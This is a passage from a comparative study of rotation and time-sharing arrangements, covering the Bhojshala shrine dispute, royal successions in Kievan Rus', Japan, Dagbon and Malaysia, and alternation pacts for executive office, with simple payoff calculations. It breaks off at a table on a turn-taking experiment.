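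The court let both groups worship at the same time. Because the building has a single gate, officials proposed barricades to create separate passages. They also proposed passes to limit the number of Muslims. The authorities deployed nearly 8,000 police and paramilitaries for the day, according to Outlook India's *Supreme Court Sets Time-Sharing Formula For Worship At Bhojshala Amid Tight Security*.

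The judges also told both sides to keep to the 2003 timetable until the High Court had decided the main case. They quoted this direction again in April in the Supreme Court of India's *Maulana Kamaluddin Welfare Society Versus Hindu Front for Justice & Ors* (2026). The High Court decided the case on 15 May, declaring the building a temple of Saraswati and cancelling the Muslims' right to pray there on Fridays. It said they could apply for land elsewhere in the district.

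The High Court relied on an ASI survey that found the remains of an older temple under the present monument. The Muslim side calls the survey biased. The court also dismissed the 1935 order as a mere administrative arrangement (SCC Online, *The Bhojshala Complex Judgment*, 2026) and applied principles from the Ayodhya case.

India's parliament had tried to prevent such cases. The Places of Worship Act of 1991 freezes the religious character of every place of worship, except the one at Ayodhya, as it stood at independence in 1947. This freeze resembles the Christian Status Quo in Jerusalem. But according to SCC Online, the High Court held that the Act does not cover Dhar because the building is a protected ancient monument.

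On 14 July the Supreme Court refused to suspend the High Court's ruling. It ordered the state to provide an open space near the monument for Friday prayers, "without prejudice to the rights of both sides" (IANS, *SC refuses interim stay on MP HC's Bhojshala verdict*, 2026). It also barred the ASI from altering the structure without permission (Telangana Today, *Supreme Court allows Friday namaz near Bhojshala on ad hoc basis*, 2026).

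The state then offered a site 1.3 kilometres away by road. The Muslims returned to court and asked for a site close enough that they could see the building while they prayed. On 30 July the judges chose plot 596, which belongs to a Muslim shrine next door, and left the two sides free to agree on another plot, according to The Pioneer's *SC permits Muslims to offer Friday prayers on dargah land* (2026).

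By late October Muslims were praying every Friday on plot 612, behind the monument, according to the Hindi newspaper Nai Dunia (2026). Four petitions asked the Supreme Court to overturn the High Court's ruling and restore prayer inside the monument. On 29 October the judges gave the parties four weeks to file documents.

### When the enforcer takes a side

Hassner expects forced divisions of shrines to be short-lived and violent. The record of these sites is mixed.

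| Site and rule | In force | Enforcer | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebron: separate halls, ten exclusive days each | Since 1994 | Israeli army | Israel took over planning in 2026, but the halls remain divided |
| Temple Mount: Muslims pray, others visit | Since 1967 | Israeli police, with the Waqf running the site | Police now allow Jewish prayer |
| Ayodhya: a railing between the courtyards | 1850s–1949 | British officials, then Indian ones | Officials left the idols in the mosque |
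| Ayodhya: three equal shares | Never | Courts | The Supreme Court gave one side the whole site |
| Dhar: Tuesdays and Fridays | 2003–2026 | ASI and state police | The High Court ended Muslim prayer inside |

The rules that took effect lasted for decades. They weakened or collapsed when the people enforcing them came to favour one claimant. At Ayodhya the railing survived a lawsuit and a riot under British officials, who belonged to neither religion, but lasted only two years after independence. At Dhar the state argued for moving the Muslims' prayers in January, and its chief minister welcomed the May ruling, as IANS's *CM Mohan Yadav hails Bhojshala verdict as triumph for cultural heritage* (2026) reports. On the Temple Mount the police once stopped Jews from praying, but the minister in charge of the police now prays there.

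An enforcer can be fair even if it shares a religion with one claimant. Israel was a Jewish state in 1967, when it stopped Goren, and the princely state that allowed Muslim prayer at Dhar in 1935 had a Hindu ruler. Dayan wanted to avoid a war with the Muslim world, and few Israeli voters then cared about praying on the Mount. Ben-Gvir's voters do care, and Jordan's warnings have so far done his government little harm. As with the condominiums, the stronger side kept to the arrangement as long as breaking it would have done that side more harm than good.

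Hayden's theory that rivals share a shrine only while neither can overcome the other fits these cases better than it fits the Holy Sepulchre. However, the stronger side at Dhar and Ayodhya won in court, where the judges had reasons beyond the balance of power. Hindus there would say that the earlier compromises were the injustice and that the courts corrected it. A court deciding who owns a building will usually name one owner, so any timetable for sharing a shrine is only a stopgap until judgment. The British avoided such a ruling at the Holy Sepulchre because the commission that would have decided the churches' claims never met.

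Courts can also use a sharing arrangement as evidence for ending it. The judges at Ayodhya gave weight to Hindu worship in the outer courtyard, which the British had permitted as part of a compromise. At Dhar the High Court cited the continuity of Hindu worship "though regulated overtime". A community that lets its rival worship on Tuesdays may therefore strengthen the rival's claim to exclusive use, just as a church in Jerusalem risks losing a chapel if it lets another church repair the roof. The Supreme Court's phrase "without prejudice" addresses this problem, because it means that using the temporary prayer space will not affect either side's claims. The timetable of 2003 would have been safer with a similar promise that bound later courts.

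None of these divisions began with an agreement between the two communities, which probably made them easier to attack. But the sultan also imposed the Status Quo on the Christian churches, and it has lasted much longer.

### What would show that turns can last

The timetable at Dhar ran for 23 years, so Hindus and Muslims can evidently use one building on different days. Stronger evidence would come from a timetable that lasted through a change of government, where the new rulers sympathised with one community but still protected the other's turn. It should also hold without thousands of police on dates when both communities need the same hours. Researchers would need to look for such cases among lesser-known shrines, because peaceful timetables get little news coverage.

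Israel's next government could provide some of this evidence if it restored the ban on Jewish prayer, or if the army continued to give Muslims the whole Hebron shrine on their ten days. The Supreme Court's decision on Dhar may provide a clearer test. If the judges restore the Friday prayers, a state government that welcomed their end will have to protect them. If they uphold the High Court, Dhar will be weak evidence against division by time, because a ruling on what the building is will have ended the timetable, rather than worshippers failing to keep to their days.

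## Can royal lines take turns on a throne? Kievan Rus', Japan, Dagbon and Malaysia

Several royal families have tried taking turns on a throne, though Fearon doubted that rival princes could do so. In Kievan Rus' and medieval Japan the attempts ended in civil war, and in Dagbon, a kingdom in northern Ghana, a long quarrel over the succession led to the killing of a king in 2002. Malaysia has rotated its throne among nine ruling families since 1957 without violence. One explanation is that rotation lasts where the office is weak, the order of succession is clear and each line has its own territory to return to.

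### Brothers before sons in Kievan Rus'

Kievan Rus' was a group of principalities in eastern Europe that a single dynasty ruled until the Mongols conquered them around 1240. The prince of Kiev was the senior ruler. The nineteenth-century historian Sergei Soloviev set out the classic account of the succession, in which Kiev passed from brother to brother. When all the brothers had died, it went to the next generation, starting with the eldest son of the eldest brother who had reigned. A prince whose father had never held Kiev, whom historians call an *izgoi*, could not hold it himself.

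Suppose that a prince of Kiev leaves three sons, and that the middle one dies while his elder brother is on the throne.

- Andrei, the eldest son, reigns first.
  - His son Ivan reigns third.
  - His son Lev reigns fourth.
- Boris, the second son, dies before his turn.
  - His son Roman is shut out, along with all Roman's descendants.
- Gleb, the youngest son, reigns second.
  - His son Oleg reigns fifth.

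Roman may be older and abler than Oleg, but he has lost his place because his father died too soon.

The towns supposedly formed a ladder as well, so that whenever a prince died, everyone below him moved up one town. Before his death in 1054, Yaroslav the Wise gave Kiev to his eldest surviving son, Iziaslav, and four lesser towns to the younger sons, and told them to obey Iziaslav as a father. Dimnik (2008), in *Dynastic Burials in Kiev before 1240*, notes that under this "so-called testament" no son was to make Kiev his hereditary possession. A move up the ladder did happen in 1057, when the prince of Smolensk died and his brothers moved the youngest, Igor, there from Vladimir in Volhynia.

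Much of what followed doesn't fit. In 1073 two of the brothers drove Iziaslav out of Kiev, and one of them, Sviatoslav, took his place. The main chronicle was compiled decades after Yaroslav's death, by monks who had good reason to preach obedience to elder brothers. Ostrowski (2012), in *Systems of Succession in Rus' and Steppe Societies*, notes that historians still dispute whether there was a system, how it operated and how long it lasted. A fixed ladder of towns is much more doubtful than a preference for seniority, which seems well attested. In 1093, when the last of the brothers died in Kiev, his son Vladimir Monomakh stood aside for Iziaslav's son Sviatopolk, who was senior to him.

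Taking turns among brothers also gets harder with each generation. If every prince has three sons who grow up, there are 3 brothers, then 9 cousins, then 27 second cousins. At ten years a reign, the nine cousins would need 90 years to have one turn each. Most would die waiting, and their sons would then lose their claim. The rule against izgoi keeps the queue short but creates princes who have armed followers and no lawful way to advance. One of them, Yaroslav's grandson Rostislav, whose father had died before Yaroslav, seized the distant town of Tmutarakan in 1064 and died there of poison. Almost all of the family's many hundreds of recorded members descended from Vladimir, who ruled Kiev from 980 to 1015, according to the book review *Dimnik, Power Politics in Kievan Rus'*.

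In 1097, after four years of war over Chernigov, the leading princes met at Liubech and agreed that each branch would keep the lands its father had held. Even Rostislav's sons received towns. But the princes did not say who would have Kiev after Sviatopolk. Violence resumed within weeks, when one of the participants persuaded Sviatopolk that Rostislav's son Vasilko was plotting against them, and they had Vasilko blinded.

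When Sviatopolk died in 1113, the people of Kiev invited Monomakh to rule, although he had senior cousins in the Chernigov branch. His sons ruled after him. In 1139 Vsevolod, from the Chernigov branch, took Kiev by force even though his father had never reigned there. In 1169 a coalition of eleven princes sacked the city. Its organizer, Andrey Bogolyubsky, by then the strongest prince in Rus', stayed in his own principality in the north-east and gave Kiev to a brother.

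### Japan's two imperial lines

Japan limited the claimant lines to two. Emperor Go-Saga retired in 1246, and two of his sons reigned in succession. He died in 1272 without settling whose descendants should come next. The elder brother's line became known as the Jimyōin and the younger brother's as the Daikakuji. Both appealed to the shogunate, the military government at Kamakura that held most of the real power.

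The shogunate supervised a loose alternation. The elder line had two reigns in a row between 1287 and 1301, and after that the throne passed to the other line at each succession. In 1317 the shogunate negotiated an understanding that the lines would alternate about every ten years. Alternation probably suited the shogunate, since two lines competing for its favour were less likely to unite against it. Each line also had its own large estates, so an emperor who stepped down did not become poor.

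The alternation failed because of Go-Daigo, an emperor of the younger line whose descendants all faced exclusion from the succession. He took the throne in 1318 as a grown man, when many emperors were children. His family meant him to hold it only until his late brother's son was ready. The nephew died in 1326, and Go-Daigo wanted his own son to succeed him, but the other line was due the next reign and the shogunate upheld its claim. His position was like that of an izgoi, except that he was already on the throne.

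In 1331 the shogunate discovered that Emperor Go-Daigo was plotting against it, replaced him with an emperor from the elder line and sent him into exile. He escaped, and in 1333 warriors who had deserted the shogunate destroyed it in his name. Go-Daigo then tried to rule in person and ended the alternation between the two lines. Ashikaga Takauji, a general who had helped him win, soon turned against him and in 1336 put an emperor of the elder line on the throne in Kyoto. Go-Daigo fled south to the mountains of Yoshino and set up a rival court. The Northern and Southern Courts fought on and off for 56 years.

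The shogun Yoshimitsu, Takauji's grandson, ended the split in 1392. The southern emperor, Go-Kameyama, agreed to return to Kyoto and hand over the imperial regalia in exchange for a promise that the two lines would alternate again, but they never did. In 1412 the northern emperor abdicated in favour of his own son, and when that son died childless in 1428, the shogunate chose another northern prince. Southern loyalists raided the palace in 1443 and carried off one of the regalia, but no southern emperor ever reigned again. In 1911 Emperor Meiji, a descendant of the northern line, declared that the southern emperors had been the legitimate ones, which by then posed no threat to his own line's hold on the throne.

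The promise of 1392 had the same weakness that Powell sees in a lottery. Go-Kameyama gave up his court and the regalia at once, while the northern line did not have to do anything until the throne next fell vacant. By then he had nothing left to bargain with, and the shogun who enforced the deal was the northern line's patron.

### Dagbon's two gates

The king of Dagbon, the Ya-Na, sits on a pile of animal skins instead of a throne, so his subjects "enskin" him. He appoints chiefs throughout the kingdom. Two branches of the royal family, or "gates", descend from the brothers Abudu and Andani, who both reigned in the nineteenth century. When Andani was dying in 1899, he advised his children to let Abudu's eldest son succeed him. Andani's eldest son refused and backed another candidate, who reigned for seven weeks. Abudu's son then became Ya-Na with German support.

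From 1938 to 2002 the order of kings was Andani, Abudu, Abudu, Andani, Abudu, Andani. The alternation broke in 1954, when an Abudu son followed his father. In Graphic Online's *Peace in sight Andanis and Abudus agree to road map*, the Asantehene, the king of the Asante people in southern Ghana, also traces the dispute to the 1950s. The 1954 succession broke a rule only if the gates were required to alternate. *Modern History and the Chieftaincy Crisis*, a chapter of a Dagbon drummer's oral history, A Drummer's Testament, refers to the "fallacy of the claim of rotation". The two gates also disagreed about who should choose the king. The Andanis favoured a few traditional elders who consulted diviners, while the Abudus defended a larger committee of chiefs that dated from 1948.

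With no agreed rule, national governments decided who would reign. A civilian government recognised an Abudu, Mahamadu IV, in 1969. A military government removed him in 1974 and recognised an Andani, Yakubu II, who reigned for 28 years. The Abudus could not know how long they would wait, but they could see that it might be a lifetime. At the earlier discount of a tenth a year, a turn worth 100 now is worth about 5 to a party that must wait 28 years for it.

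Mahamadu died in 1988, and the Andanis would not allow him a king's funeral in the palace. Only a king's son can become Ya-Na, so the ceremony would have strengthened the claims of Mahamadu's sons. In March 2002, after three days of fighting around the palace at Yendi, attackers killed Yakubu and about 40 of his people. The courts acquitted two men whom witnesses had seen with parts of Yakubu's body, according to MyJoyOnline's *Peace beckons at last in Dagbon as Asantehene announces roadmap*.

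The government asked three other kings, led by the Asantehene, to mediate. The text in Daily Post's *Peace Agreement For Abudu and Andani* records that both gates signed a road map in March 2006 and met the mediators again in November 2007. They then deadlocked for a decade. The mediators' solution was to hold both funerals. *Nana Addo endorses final roadmap to peace in Dagbon* (Nyabor, 2018) reports that Ghana's president put the plan into an executive order. Mahamadu's funeral came first, in December 2018, and Yakubu's followed in January after a week's pause. Yakubu's son, then regent, objected strongly in a letter to the president, published by Citinewsroom (2018), saying that the mediators' decisions did not fit Dagbon's customs and served an agenda.

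The kingmakers chose the chief of Savelugu, who became Ya-Na Abukari II on 25 January 2019. He was an Andani, like the murdered king, but not a son of Yakubu. In *Reflections on the Passing of the Ya Na and the Future of Dagbon*, Braimah (2026) writes that many people welcomed him because he did not come directly from the entrenched rival lines.

Abukari used his power of appointment to reassure the other side. He told the president, in a meeting that MyJoyOnline covered, that he had given Abudus 25 of the first 36 vacant chieftaincies he filled. Appointments affect the succession because a new Ya-Na is chosen from the chiefs of Karaga, Savelugu and Mion, according to Graphic Online's *Nation mourns Ya-Na Abukari II*. A king who filled all three posts with his own relatives would leave the other gate with no eligible candidate. Graphic Online's *Naa Alhassan II, the new Mion Lana* reports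 that the current chief of Mion is the son of an Abudu king.

Abukari died in South Africa in July 2026, and the first handover under the settlement has yet to happen. Under strict alternation, an Abudu should succeed him. Abukari's eldest son is regent, and in Graphic Online's *Eldest son of late Ya-Na enskinned as Dagbon Regent* he calls rotation a "sacred agreement" and promises to respect it. The education minister, Haruna Iddrisu, has called for a definitive framework for the rotation, according to Rainbow Radio Online's *Education Minister advocates rotating Dagbon royal succession following Ya-Na's passing* (2026). His call suggests that the details are still not firm enough. The regent was still receiving mourners at the palace at the end of August, according to allAfrica's *Ghana* (2026).

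Even a clear order between gates would not be enough, because the rule also has to say which person from the gate takes the skin. Among the neighbouring Nanumba, two men from the same gate claimed it after their king died in 1999, according to *Chieftaincy Succession Dispute in Nanun, Northern Ghana*.

### Malaysia's five-year kings

Malaysia avoids this problem by leaving the choice of person to each state. Nine of its thirteen states have royal rulers, who elect one of themselves king of the whole country for five years. Each of these states has only one candidate for the national throne, however large its royal family grows. Most state thrones pass from father to son, but in Perak three branches of the royal family take turns, and in Negeri Sembilan four territorial chiefs choose the ruler.

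In the Conference of Rulers, the rulers vote by secret ballot on whether the ruler of the first state on a list is suitable. He needs five votes. If he declines or falls short, they consider the ruler of the next state. In 1957, the ruler of Johor declined and the others rejected the ruler of Pahang. The law still requires an election, but since every state had its first turn, the Conference has by convention kept to the resulting order: Negeri Sembilan, Selangor, Perlis, Terengganu, Kedah, Kelantan, Pahang, Johor and Perak.

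The rotation has continued despite a resignation and a sultan's illness. In January 2019 Muhammad V of Kelantan resigned after about two years, the first king to do so, and gave no public reason. Pahang was next, but its sultan was very ill, so he abdicated in favour of his son Abdullah. The rulers elected Abdullah less than three weeks after the resignation. He began a full term instead of finishing Kelantan's, and Kelantan moved to the end of the order. Ibrahim of Johor succeeded him on 31 January 2024 and was still king in October 2026, when he attended a Conference meeting, according to The Star's *King attends second day of 273rd conference of rulers* (2026).

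A dispute over a state throne could still cause trouble. Malaysiakini's *Conference of Rulers postponed, spotlight falls on N Sembilan polls* (2026) reports that the Conference postponed a meeting in June 2026 amid a contest over the throne of Negeri Sembilan. Malaysiakini's *Tuanku Muhriz's position reinforced with invitation to Conference of Rulers* (2026) reports that in October it invited the incumbent, Muhriz, but he was to attend only the preliminary session. Perak comes before Negeri Sembilan in the rotation, so if the current king and his successor from Perak serve full terms, Negeri Sembilan has until 2034 to settle who its ruler is.

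### Weak office, clear order, a home to return to

| Throne | Power of the office | Order | Each line's home | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiev | Strong | Disputed | Insecure until 1097 | Repeated wars |
| Japan | Weak, until Go-Daigo tried to rule | Loose | Landed estates | Two rival courts from 1336 |
| Dagbon | Strong within the kingdom | Disputed | No reserved territory | A king killed; settlement since 2019 |
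| Malaysia | Mostly ceremonial | Clear | A state throne | Peaceful since 1957 |

Whether a king steps down when his term ends should depend on both the power of the office and the home he can return to. Suppose the throne is worth 50 to him and his home territory is worth 60. He can leave and keep his home, or he can try to stay, with a 40% chance of keeping both and a 60% chance of losing both. Trying to stay is worth 44 on average (40% of 110), so he leaves. If the throne is worth 150, trying to stay is worth 84, so he takes the risk. A king with no home has nothing to lose by trying, whatever the throne is worth.

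Long waits are also bearable because the office is weak. Perak had its first turn in 1989, 32 years after Negeri Sembilan. At the same discount, that turn was worth only about 3% as much as going first. Families who greatly valued the shared throne would be unlikely to have accepted this, but Malaysia's rulers could because they already had thrones of their own.

Japan is the main evidence that these conditions are not enough. Its emperors had little power and its two lines had estates, but Go-Daigo thought he could make the office strong, and for three years he did. The important factor is how much power a holder believes he could gain, which may be far more than the office has when he takes it. Malaysia's kingship has also gained some power. King Abdullah had real influence over who became prime minister in 2020, 2021 and 2022, when elections and defections left no party with a clear majority,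 but he still left the throne on time.

Malaysia is the only one of the four that meets all three conditions, so the comparison cannot show which of them makes rotation last. Malaysia's rotation has also lasted only 69 years, not much longer than the roughly six decades between Go-Saga's death and the crisis of 1331. The number of participants may be just as important. A Malaysian king who refused to leave would face eight other rulers whose own turns would be delayed. In Japan and Dagbon, the waiting line could rely only on itself and whichever government was in power.

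## Does the first holder hand over? Alternation pacts for executive office

In an alternation pact, parties agree to hold the top executive office one after the other. Unlike Malaysia's kings, who return to thrones in their own states, party leaders who take turns as president or prime minister have no comparable position to return to, and most hold far more power while in office. The pact therefore depends on whether the party that goes first gives up an office it could try to keep.

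### When refusal pays

Suppose two parties agree to alternate in office, and the first has just finished its term. The next term is worth 1 to whichever party holds it, and each later term is worth 90% of the one before. If the first party hands over, it gets nothing from the next term, 0.9 from the one after, nothing from the third, 0.729 from the fourth, and so on, for a total of 0.9/(1 − 0.81), or about 4.7.

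The party could instead refuse to leave. Suppose refusing lowers its payoff by 1, through strikes, lost allies or foreign sanctions. The party keeps the office for good if the refusal works, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, and never governs again if it fails. With a probability p of success, refusing is worth 10p − 1, which is more than the 4.7 from leaving when p is above about 0.57.

The pact is therefore in most danger where the office helps its holder win such a fight. A president who appoints the generals, the judges and the people who count the votes may well have a better than 0.57 chance of winning, while a prime minister whom parliament can dismiss usually has a much lower chance. A larger penalty for refusing to hand over also protects the pact. With a penalty of 3, refusing is worthwhile only if p exceeds 0.77, and with a penalty above about 5.3, it is never worthwhile.

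Many coalition pacts provide for only one handover before the next election, so the first party has no later turn to lose. If refusing could win it permanent office, a p of just over 0.1 would be enough to make refusal worthwhile. Elections protect these pacts, because a prime minister who refuses to leave can usually stay only until the next vote. The prize is then worth about 1, so refusing gains nothing if the penalty is also 1, even when success is certain, but if the penalty is 0.2, refusing is worthwhile once p exceeds 0.2.

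### Colombia's National Front

Colombia's Liberals and Conservatives fought a civil conflict in the 1940s and 1950s, La Violencia, that killed about 200,000 people. In 1953 General Gustavo Rojas Pinilla overthrew the Conservative president, Laureano Gómez, and gave the two parties a common enemy. In July 1956 the Liberal leader Alberto Lleras Camargo visited Gómez in exile in Spain, and they agreed at Benidorm to restore civilian rule through a coalition. Leaders of both parties made a second pact in Bogotá in March 1957, and strikes and protests drove Rojas out in May. In July Lleras and Gómez settled the terms of power-sharing at Sitges, in Spain.

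About 95% of voters approved the plan in a plebiscite that December, the first national vote in which Colombian women took part. For 12 years each party would have half the seats in Congress, half the cabinet and half the government jobs, and most laws would need a two-thirds majority.

The plebiscite did not require the parties to alternate the presidency. They had expected the first president to be a Conservative, but the Conservatives could not agree on a candidate. Gómez's faction, which had won 28 of the party's 40 Senate seats, blocked Guillermo León Valencia, so the parties settled on Lleras, a Liberal. They agreed to alternate after him and lengthened the arrangement to 16 years, and Congress wrote both terms into the constitution in 1959.

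All four presidents of the National Front, as the coalition was called, left on time:

- Alberto Lleras Camargo, Liberal, 1958–1962
- Guillermo León Valencia, Conservative, 1962–1966
- Carlos Lleras Restrepo, Liberal, 1966–1970
- Misael Pastrana, Conservative, 1970–1974

The 1962 handover is the hardest to explain by strength alone. The Liberals had won 58% of the congressional vote in 1958 and could probably have won an open presidential election. But a party that broke the pact risked restarting a war that neither side had been able to win.

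Sharing the government jobs may have helped too, mainly because a president who tried to stay would have needed the cooperation of ministers, officials and senators from the party he was cheating, which lowers p. Sharing the jobs does little to make waiting more attractive. If half the value of a term comes from jobs and budgets, which the parties split equally whoever is president, handing over is worth 4.9 instead of 4.7, and the threshold for p rises only from 0.57 to 0.59.

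The greatest threat to the pact came from outside it, when Rojas returned to politics at the head of ANAPO, a populist movement whose candidates ran under the labels of the two permitted parties. In April 1970 it was the Conservatives' turn, so all four presidential candidates were at least nominally Conservatives. Early counts on the radio put Rojas ahead of Pastrana, the National Front's candidate. The government stopped the broadcasts, and the next day Pastrana was leading. He won by 63,557 votes, or 1.6 percentage points. President Lleras Restrepo imposed a curfew and put Rojas under house arrest.

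Historians still disagree about whether officials stole the election. Carlos Augusto Noriega, the minister in charge of the vote, later published a book alleging fraud. Either way, a Liberal president used the power of the state to protect the Conservatives' turn against an outsider. This is unusually strong evidence that the partners kept their promises to each other and that the voters' choice counted for little.

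Some of Rojas's supporters formed the M-19, a guerrilla group named after the date of the election, 19 April. Two other guerrilla armies, the FARC and the ELN, had emerged in 1964. Critics of the National Front blame it for these wars because it left other parties no lawful way to win power. The pact is only part of the explanation, since conflicts over land were older and the Cuban revolution inspired rebels across Latin America. Dissidents could also compete inside the two parties. Alfonso López Michelsen led a breakaway Liberal movement and ran for president in 1962, but his votes were void because it was the Conservatives' turn. He later rejoined the party and won the open election of 1974.

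The National Front lasted its intended 16 years, and the two parties did not return to war with each other. However, counting only violence between the partners will overstate the success of a pact that excludes everyone else.

### Prime ministers who take turns

Israel tried rotation after an election in July 1984 left its two largest parties unable to govern alone. Shimon Peres of the Labour-led Alignment became prime minister that September, and Yitzhak Shamir of Likud was to replace him after 25 months. Their agreement had no legal force. Peres had become popular by 1986, and some of his colleagues wanted a pretext for an early election. He still handed over in October, a few days late, and served as Shamir's foreign minister.

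In 2020 Benjamin Netanyahu of Likud and Benny Gantz put their rotation into a Basic Law, the nearest thing Israel has to a constitution. Netanyahu would serve first, and Gantz would replace him in November 2021. Gantz received the new title of alternate prime minister and would take over automatically if Netanyahu dissolved parliament early. But if parliament failed to pass a budget, it would dissolve and Netanyahu would stay on as caretaker until the election. No budget passed by the deadline in December 2020. Gantz's party accused Netanyahu of blocking it to avoid the handover, while Likud accused Gantz's party of going back on its commitments. Netanyahu stayed in office until June 2021, and Gantz never became prime minister.

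The pact written into a Basic Law failed, although the one with no legal force held. The law made it hard for Netanyahu to refuse openly to hand over, but letting a budget deadline pass was much easier. He was also on trial for corruption, which may have given him more reason than most politicians to stay in office.

The next Israeli rotation, between Naftali Bennett and Yair Lapid, led to a handover 14 months early. Bennett went first in June 2021, although his party had won only 7 seats to Lapid's 17. When their coalition lost its majority a year later, they dissolved parliament and Lapid took over as the pact required. He governed for six months as a caretaker instead of the two years he had expected.

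After losing his majority in October 2026, Netanyahu offered another rotation, this time to Gadi Eisenkot, a former military chief who had the mandate to form a government. According to the Israeli news site Walla, one version would have kept Netanyahu in office for three or four more months, followed by two years for Eisenkot. Netanyahu later offered Eisenkot the first turn. Eisenkot's party rejected this on 4 December and said that Netanyahu's conduct showed why Israel had to replace him, according to Al-Monitor's *Eisenkot promises new Israel government next week, rejecting Netanyahu* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Israel's Eisenkot says ready for minority government to oust Netanyahu* (2026) reports that two days later Eisenkot told the president he would present a minority government to parliament.

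The party that goes first can't lose its turn to a partner who won't leave, but the waiting partner can still ruin its time in office. When Gadi Eisenkot was offered the first turn, an analysis in The Jerusalem Post, *Benjamin Netanyahu rotation offer puts Gadi Eisenkot, Naftali Bennett in political bind*, predicted that Netanyahu would try to sabotage Eisenkot's term "at every turn". The Jerusalem Post's *Benjamin Netanyahu renews unity gov't offer to Gadi Eisenkot* reports that Eisenkot also accused Netanyahu of refusing to discuss core policy. The broken rotation of 2020 probably made the offer harder to trust, but Eisenkot also refused because he thought he could govern without Netanyahu.

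Ireland's rotations have been much calmer. Its two traditional governing parties, Fianna Fáil and Fine Gael, grew out of opposing sides in the civil war of 1922–23 and had never shared a cabinet before 2020. Micheál Martin of Fianna Fáil became Taoiseach (prime minister) in June 2020 and made way for Fine Gael's Leo Varadkar in December 2022. The parties moved the date by two days so that Martin could attend a European summit. They made a similar deal after the 2024 election, with Martin first again and Fine Gael's Simon Harris due to take over in November 2027. *After Fine Gael's 15 years in Government* (The Irish Times, November 2026) noted that Harris was about a year from returning to the job. Fianna Fáil won ten more seats than Fine Gael in 2024, compared with three more in 2020, so the coming handover will be a somewhat harder test.

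Romania's first rotation went ahead after a short delay. Nicolae Ciucă of the National Liberals was due to hand over to the Social Democrat Marcel Ciolacu in May 2023, but a teachers' strike held up the change until June. Under a later pact, the National Liberal Ilie Bolojan became prime minister in June 2025 and was to hand over to a Social Democrat in 2027. Parliament voted his government out in May 2026, so that handover will not happen.

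The parties then argued about who would go first in a new rotation. A small reformist party proposed alternating with the Social Democrats and going first itself, according to Agerpres' *REPER* (2026). The Social Democrats' leader, Sorin Grindeanu, said he would accept rotation if his own party went first, according to Romania Insider's *Romanian Social Democrat leader backs government rotation agreement* (2026).

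If everyone expected the handover, the order would matter little, because the second turn would be worth 90% as much as the first. A party that doubts the handover has much more reason to insist on going first. The quarrel over who went first therefore suggests that the parties did not trust one another to hand over, though going first also brings control of the next budget and appointments.

After three nominees had failed to form a government, parliament approved one under Luca Niculescu by 280 votes to 58, according to China National Radio. Niculescu, an independent diplomat, leads a minority government, and Euronews' *Romanian PM and cabinet sworn in ending months of political deadlock* (2026) reports analysts' warnings that the calm may not last. The parties have, for now, solved the problem of who goes first by choosing a prime minister from outside their ranks.

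In Bulgaria, Nikolai Denkov became prime minister in June 2023 and was to swap jobs after nine months with his deputy, Mariya Gabriel, from the rival party GERB. He resigned on schedule in March 2024, but the two sides failed to agree on the other ministers and on reforms of the courts and security services, so Gabriel could not form a government and the country held another election. A pact that fixes only who will be prime minister leaves the parties to negotiate the rest of the cabinet when the outgoing side has the least reason to make concessions.

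### When soldiers are involved

Burundi's president had more means of resisting a handover than any of these prime ministers. Pierre Buyoya belonged to the Tutsi minority, which dominated the army, and had twice taken power in a coup. Under a peace deal that Nelson Mandela mediated, Buyoya would lead a transitional government for 18 months from November 2001, with Domitien Ndayizeye, from the Hutu majority, as vice-president. Ndayizeye would be president for the second 18 months, with a different Tutsi as vice-president. Many Burundians doubted that Buyoya would leave, but he handed over on 30 April 2003.

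Buyoya may have had a good chance of keeping the presidency by force, so he most likely handed it over because of the consequences of trying. Neighbouring states had already imposed sanctions on Burundi after his 1996 coup. South African soldiers were in the country to protect politicians returning from exile, and the government depended on foreign aid. Tutsi officers also kept their positions for the time being, so Buyoya's supporters were still protected after he left office. The handover did not end the civil war, since the main rebel groups had not signed the peace deal. The largest of them made its own agreement that November. Negotiators in Cyprus have also discussed a rotating presidency.

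Yugoslavia's rotation worked for ten years before it failed. After its long-time ruler Tito died in 1980, the country had a collective presidency with one member from each of its six republics and two provinces. The members took turns as chair, each for a year. The chair could do little alone, but the presidency as a whole commanded the army.

Each new chair needed five votes out of eight, which was normally a formality. By 1991 Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milošević, controlled the votes of Serbia and both provinces, and Montenegro was his ally. On 15 May the chair was due to pass to Stipe Mesić from Croatia, which was preparing to leave the federation, but he got only four votes. The Serbian side argued that a man who wanted to break up Yugoslavia should not chair its presidency. Under pressure from the European Community, the members elected him at the end of June, but by then Croatia and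 Slovenia had declared independence and fighting had begun. Mesić had little control over the army and resigned in December.

Waiting for another turn is also less attractive with eight participants than with two. In the earlier calculation, a party that gets only one turn in eight values handing over at about 0.84 instead of 4.7. If it could win permanent office, refusing would be the better choice once p passed about 0.18. A Malaysian king who overstayed would have eight other rulers against him, but Milošević faced only four opposing votes, and he only had to stop Mesić, a Croat, from taking the chair, not win it permanently. Automatic succession would have denied him that veto, but it would not have made the army obey Mesić.

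| Pact | Enforcement | Did the handover happen? |
|---|---|---|
| Colombia, 1958–74 | Constitution; each party had half of Congress and the cabinet | Yes, every time |
| Yugoslavia, 1980–91 | Constitution, with a vote on each new chair | Yes until 1990; blocked for six weeks in 1991 |
| Israel, 1984–88 | Coalition agreement without legal force | Yes |
| Burundi, 2001–03 | Peace deal, foreign mediators and troops | Yes |
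| Israel, 2020 | Basic Law | No |
| Ireland, 2020–22 | Coalition agreement and a vote in parliament | Yes |
| Israel, 2021–22 | Basic Law and coalition agreement | Yes, early, to a caretaker |
| Romania, 2021–23 | Coalition agreement | Yes, a few weeks late |
| Bulgaria, 2023–24 | Loose political agreement | First holder left; second never took office |
| Ireland, since 2025 | Coalition agreement and a vote in parliament | Due in November 2027 |
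| Romania, 2025–26 | Coalition agreement | Government fell first |

The table covers only selected, well-known pacts, so its share of successful handovers can't be taken as the success rate for all such pacts. It leaves out rotations that parties discussed but rejected because they didn't trust each other, and those were the most likely to have failed. It also mixes offices with very different amounts of power. Still, formal enforcement provisions don't distinguish the pacts that succeeded from those that failed. A promise alone was enough in Israel in 1986 and in Ireland in 2022, where refusing to hand over would have gained the prime minister little time in office.

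### Do people learn to take turns?

Working out a rotation and giving up the good position when the time comes are difficulties that arise together in politics, but laboratory experiments can separate them. *Learning, Teaching, and Turn Taking in the Repeated Assignment Game* (Cason, Lau and Mui, 2012) compares two versions of a game about two fishing spots, played by 192 students at the University of Hong Kong. In each round, both players chose a spot without knowing the other's choice, and they split the catch if they chose the same one.

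| Points for a player in one round | Low conflict | High conflict |
|---|---|---|
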